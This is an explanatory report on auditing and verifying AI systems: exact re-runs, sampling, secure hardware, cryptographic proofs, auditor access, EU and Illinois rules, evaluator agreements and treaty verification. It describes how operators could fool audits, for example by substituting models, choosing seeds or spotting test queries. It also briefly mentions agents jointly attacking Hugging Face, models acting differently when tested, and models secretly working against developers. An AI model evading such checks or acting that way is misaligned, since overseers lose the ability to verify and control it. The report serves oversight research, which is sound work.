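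On Monday, the estimates were equal and each van chose at random. The planner makes the same random choice again when it is re-run with the recorded seed. One run should therefore match exactly, so the auditor doesn't need hundreds of runs to estimate how often the program goes north.

An operator could try to cheat by inventing the knowledge. Suppose it declares the planner but really uses the green van's program, which always goes north. If it could make up the two estimates each morning, it could always choose numbers for which the planner would also go north. The auditor can prevent this by checking that each step begins with the knowledge the previous step left, back to the starting estimates of 25 minutes. After an hour-long jam on the first day, the north estimate would have to be 42.5 minutes, so the planner would go south.

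The auditor also needs independent evidence of the inputs, such as the trip times. Under Cankaya's treaty proposal, devices would provide this by hashing all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. An operator could also try many seeds and declare one that gives the output it wants. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the seed, or the operator could commit to it before seeing the input.

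If re-running the declared program reproduces the output, this shows that the program would have produced it, but not that it did. An operator who declares mergesort but runs insertion sort will pass every check of the sorted lists. The test is stricter if the operator also commits to intermediate results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, suggests a hash of the activations in a model's last layer at the end of a long text, because almost any change to the earlier calculations would change the hash.

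The auditor can check a small sample and still have a good chance of finding widespread cheating. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
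| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

For a given share of false records, the total number of records hardly affects the chance of finding one, provided the total is much larger than the sample. Sampling catches repeated cheating much better than single events. If one record in a billion is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.0003% chance of finding it. A mismatch needs investigation, because either a false declaration or a hardware fault can cause it.

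### Getting the same numbers twice

With a language model, an exact match can fail because computers round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Cankaya found that these differences are mostly predictable. On Nvidia's chips with ordinary software, repeated runs agreed down to the last bit when all of the following stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form actually used
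- the way the work was divided among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in each batch

The record must also include the seed, the temperature and any other settings for choosing tokens. For an agent, it must include the files and web pages the agent read.

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* reports that giving different layers of a model to different chips left the numerical results unchanged, but dividing the calculations within each layer among chips altered them. Cankaya found unpredictable differences only with some programs for running compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive. When Cankaya switched Qwen 3 8B from one of these programs to one that uses a fixed order, repeated runs matched.

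Recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce the random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that some software skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the auditor's software makes the draw anyway, the two runs will use different random numbers from then on.

An auditor may not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In one test on a 4,000-token text, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values in one kind of block from Qwen3-4B. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also exactly reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia chips. Cankaya's program doesn't yet cover training, other manufacturers' chips or models that send each token through only some of their parts,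 as most leading models do.

Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical-length replies a day, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three high-end processors if they only had to do the arithmetic. Imitating the rounding would raise this to at least 30, which is still very few compared with the thousands of chips in a large data centre.

Operators can also prevent the differences. One method uses code whose results don't depend on the size of the batch. An early version reduced a system's speed by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek claims its V4 model does this with very little slowdown. Another method is to calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a language model on two different families of processor, ARM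 and x86-64.

If an exact match is impossible, the auditor can allow for small differences. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the software gives each possible token a total,

total = score + temperature × noise

and picks the token with the highest total. The score comes from the model and the noise from the seed. The auditor recalculates the totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest one. Suppose the auditor's highest total is 7.31, for "road", but the provider's text has "street". If the total for "street" is 7.30, rounding could easily explain the difference. If it is 4.00, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

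More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. This leaves a dishonest provider little freedom, but very small changes can still go undetected. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for several types of chip, their standard test could not reliably distinguish a model running at a temperature of 1.1 from the same model at 1.0.

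### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

Re-running an AI system exposes users' messages and the company's model weights to whoever runs the check. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that keeps data secret during processing, might avoid this. It can sign a statement of which program it loaded, and an auditor who trusts the chip's maker can rely on that statement instead of running the program again.

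Cankaya's treaty proposal assumes that rival states would not trust each other's chips. Researchers have hidden a fault in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Hidden faults are less of a problem for a customer who already trusts the manufacturer.

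Cankaya would instead put at least three computers in a sealed room at the operator's site, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each would re-run the sampled work, and a verdict could leave the room only if they agreed. A computer could pass the heavy calculations to a fast chip that nobody trusts, as long as the chip doesn't receive the expected answer and so can't copy it. The proposal is a working draft, and some of its components don't exist yet.

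A *zero-knowledge proof* could make the sealed room unnecessary, because it proves mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a committed set of weights produces a certain output from a certain input. The proving time depends heavily on whether each token gets its own proof or one proof covers the whole reply. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days of preparation, but this assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole finished reply, which would take about 13 minutes.

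At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 replies a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of all replies were false. Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but is extrapolating from much smaller models.

Proof systems such as zkLLM hide a model's weights but reveal its layout, including the number of layers. They also calculate with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of ordinary AI chips. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an unsolved problem, so an operator can prove only a close approximation of the calculation its chips performed.

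## What an outside audit can certify

Exact re-runs and cryptographic proofs are expensive, and many audits don't need them. The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim they have to support. A customer, regulator or court might ask about any of these four:

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Main way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This output broke a rule | The output, the rule, and a reliable record that the system produced the output | Someone altered the record, or left out context that made the output acceptable |
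| This service runs the declared model | Answers that match recent samples from a trusted copy of the model better than they match any likely substitute | The seller detects the auditor's questions and sends only those to the genuine model |
| This system uses the declared method | For hand-written software, the source code and evidence that the system runs it; for a neural network, the weights and tests of its intermediate steps | A different method passes the same tests, or the system runs other code |
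| Every deployed copy will behave as the tested one did | A proof that holds for everything a copy could learn, and evidence that every copy runs the code in the proof | Copies learn different things after the test, or the proof leaves out some circumstances |

An auditor can show that an output broke a rule without knowing which program produced it. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, a genuine and complete transcript is enough evidence. A claim about how every copy of the system will behave is much harder to support, because it covers copies that nobody has tested and inputs that nobody has sent yet.

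Even a careful auditor may test a slightly different version of a model from the one customers use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, therefore asks for versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Sometimes auditors also want a different version. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" one, apparently without some of its safeguards. Testing the railfree version can show what the model is able to do, but not what an ordinary customer would get.

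### One approved program in 1,000 shops

Suppose a company supplies a refund program to 1,000 online shops, and each shop runs its own copy. Customers give a reason for each claim, such as "arrived broken" or "never arrived". The program immediately pays claims of up to $200 and passes larger ones to the shop's staff. After every 50 payments for the same reason, it counts how many the shop has marked as fraudulent. If there are ten or more, it passes all claims made for that reason to staff from then on.

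An auditor reads the code, tests a new copy and approves the program. The code prevents every copy from paying a claim of more than $200 by itself, whatever it learns. The approval covers this limit for all 1,000 shops, as long as they run the approved code.

In the test, the program also paid every honest claim under $200 immediately, but that result describes only a new copy. Suppose 10% of "never arrived" claims are fraudulent in every shop. A batch of 50 contains five fraudulent claims on average, but about 2.5% of batches contain ten or more by chance. If each shop pays one batch a month, about 25 shops will have stopped paying these claims automatically after the first month, and about 260 after a year. A copy that has stopped never starts again, because without making more payments it can't learn that most claims are honest.

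A careful auditor could have predicted this from the code and an estimate of the fraud rate, though nobody could have predicted which shops would be affected.

If every copy logs its fraud counts, the auditor can list the shops that have stopped without testing any of them. If the copies also log each claim and each report of fraud, the auditor can re-run the approved program on those records. This would show whether a shop had an unlucky month or someone had altered its program. But the full logs contain customers' details, so some shops may refuse to share them.

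Reading the logs works well here because each copy's knowledge is just a few counts. If the copies were language models that kept long written memories, the logs wouldn't show how a copy would treat a particular claim, and the auditor would have to test some copies. The auditor should choose them at random, duplicate each one and give all the duplicates the same claims. Testing duplicates avoids changing what the originals have learned.

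If 25 of the 1,000 copies are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10%. When a sample of 100 contains no faulty copies, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 28 of the 1,000 are faulty. A clean sample of 300 lowers that limit to 8. To have a 95% chance of catching a single faulty copy, the auditor would have to test 950. All these figures assume the test always exposes a faulty copy.

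A sample also describes the copies only on the day of the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. They also recommend combining periodic audits with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For the refund program, approval could lapse whenever the company changes the code, and the auditor could investigate as soon as more than ten shops stop paying claims of one kind.

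Testing copies one at a time would miss anything they do together, such as the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that attack, later admitted that researchers lack good ways to oversee many agents working together.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. With only those, auditors can miss hidden triggers like the keypad's code, and they can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

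Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have two further kinds of access. *White-box* access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and activations, and retrain the model to look for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

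In 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for language models, because their code reveals so little, but it doesn't rebut the case for access to weights or training data.

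*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of system and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because a system may respond to signs of a test or learn something new afterwards. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

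One objection to deeper access is that more records are of little use to auditors who have no time to study them. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, and far more material than they could read themselves. The AuditBench experiments also give some support to methods that need less access, since the most successful tool used only outputs.

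Trade secrets are a more difficult problem because a detail of how a company trains its models may be both valuable to competitors and relevant to the models' risks. This overlap has caused disputes over what evaluators may publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

Deeper access also gives thieves more people and computers to target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights, or having them work in secure rooms. These measures protect weights better than they protect trade secrets, because an auditor can remember a training method after leaving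 the room.

By 2026, much of the debate was about who should control access and publication. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and think the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A company can also allow fairly deep access and still control what the public learns. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it read the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

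### What the law allows

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can do so to investigate EU-wide risks, or when the information a company has supplied isn't enough to determine whether the company is complying with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that fails to provide this access.

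The detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, officials can request the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, which could let them reset what it has stored or give two copies the same history.

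The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Without those logs, the company would find it harder to learn the test questions and prepare for them. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

These powers are considerable, but the Commission doesn't have to use them, and any access it requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The powers also apply only to general-purpose models, so they wouldn't cover the refund program.

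Illinois will require a different kind of audit. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with a new state law's rules on safety frameworks, which set out how a company manages catastrophic risks. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

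An Illinois audit will therefore mainly show whether a company follows its own published procedures. That is useful, but it isn't one of the four claims in the table. A company could pass even if its deployed copies had diverged, as long as it hadn't promised in its framework to check them.

The company can also remove trade secrets and security details from the report before sending it to the state and publishing it. It must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it. Violations of the law can bring penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

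### What came of the September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

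In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an earlier stage. Evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers, which includes SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

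In the following weeks, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews alone don't show what the new access has added, because METR had been publishing similar ones since October 2025.

Even METR can't see some information, including customer data and the design of Anthropic's models. Without the customer data, evaluators can't check what individual copies have learned from customers or re-run the conversations in which they learned it. They probably also can't make their own copy of the program that runs the model without the model's design. METR's access is therefore better suited to examining Anthropic's safety practices and incidents than to certifying every deployed copy.

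OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
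| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

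Thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI describes these as initial assessments, and some may lead to broader ones. It has tentatively agreed to a second assessment by METR and plans one by Transluce, with deeper access, in early 2027. So far, Anthropic has come much closer to keeping the September promise, although with only one evaluator.

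### Checking a program that another state may not read

A treaty to limit AI would create a harder version of the same problem. Each state would want to check the other's most advanced systems, but neither would want to hand over its code or weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three tasks, and only the last involves testing a particular model.

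The first task is to find the AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which would require no new technology. Chips could also report their approximate location by exchanging timed messages with servers around the world. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. The owner would keep a log of the work each chip did, and inspectors would re-run some of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The owner would also have to show that the unverified time was too short for such a run.

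For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95% of this, 360,000 chip-hours are left unverified. A banned run that needed 5 million chip-hours would take about 14 months at that rate, but 20 such data centres working together could finish it in three weeks. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

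Slow connections could make this kind of cooperation impractical. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it couldn't share the much larger updates that training requires. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code.

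The remaining task is to make sure a state submits the right model for testing. Both sides could agree on the tests and run them in a chip's trusted execution environment. They would also check that the code and weights under test matched those in use, perhaps by comparing hashes, which wouldn't reveal the code or weights themselves. This could catch a state that submitted a weaker model, but current chips may not be secure enough to stop another government from tampering with them.

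Even a test of the right model might miss something important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did this work, warns in its *Summary* of their report that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Some agreements would also require states to monitor every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in closely monitored data centres with strong security, so that nobody could run a copy elsewhere. Interviews and whistleblower protections could also help, and wouldn't require inspectors to read the program. Most of the technical methods need years of more research.

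Under a 1987 arms control treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on this precedent and data from 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. They point out that the same group of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do as well as what equipment is present.

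In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, states in two-party agreements inspected each other in 95% of cases. Agreements between many states used inspectors from an international organisation in about half of cases. For AI, the researchers propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and would visit sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely make formal accusations against a country with a powerful ally.

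An organisation that inspects AI systems could struggle to recruit. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to keep revising their methods. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.
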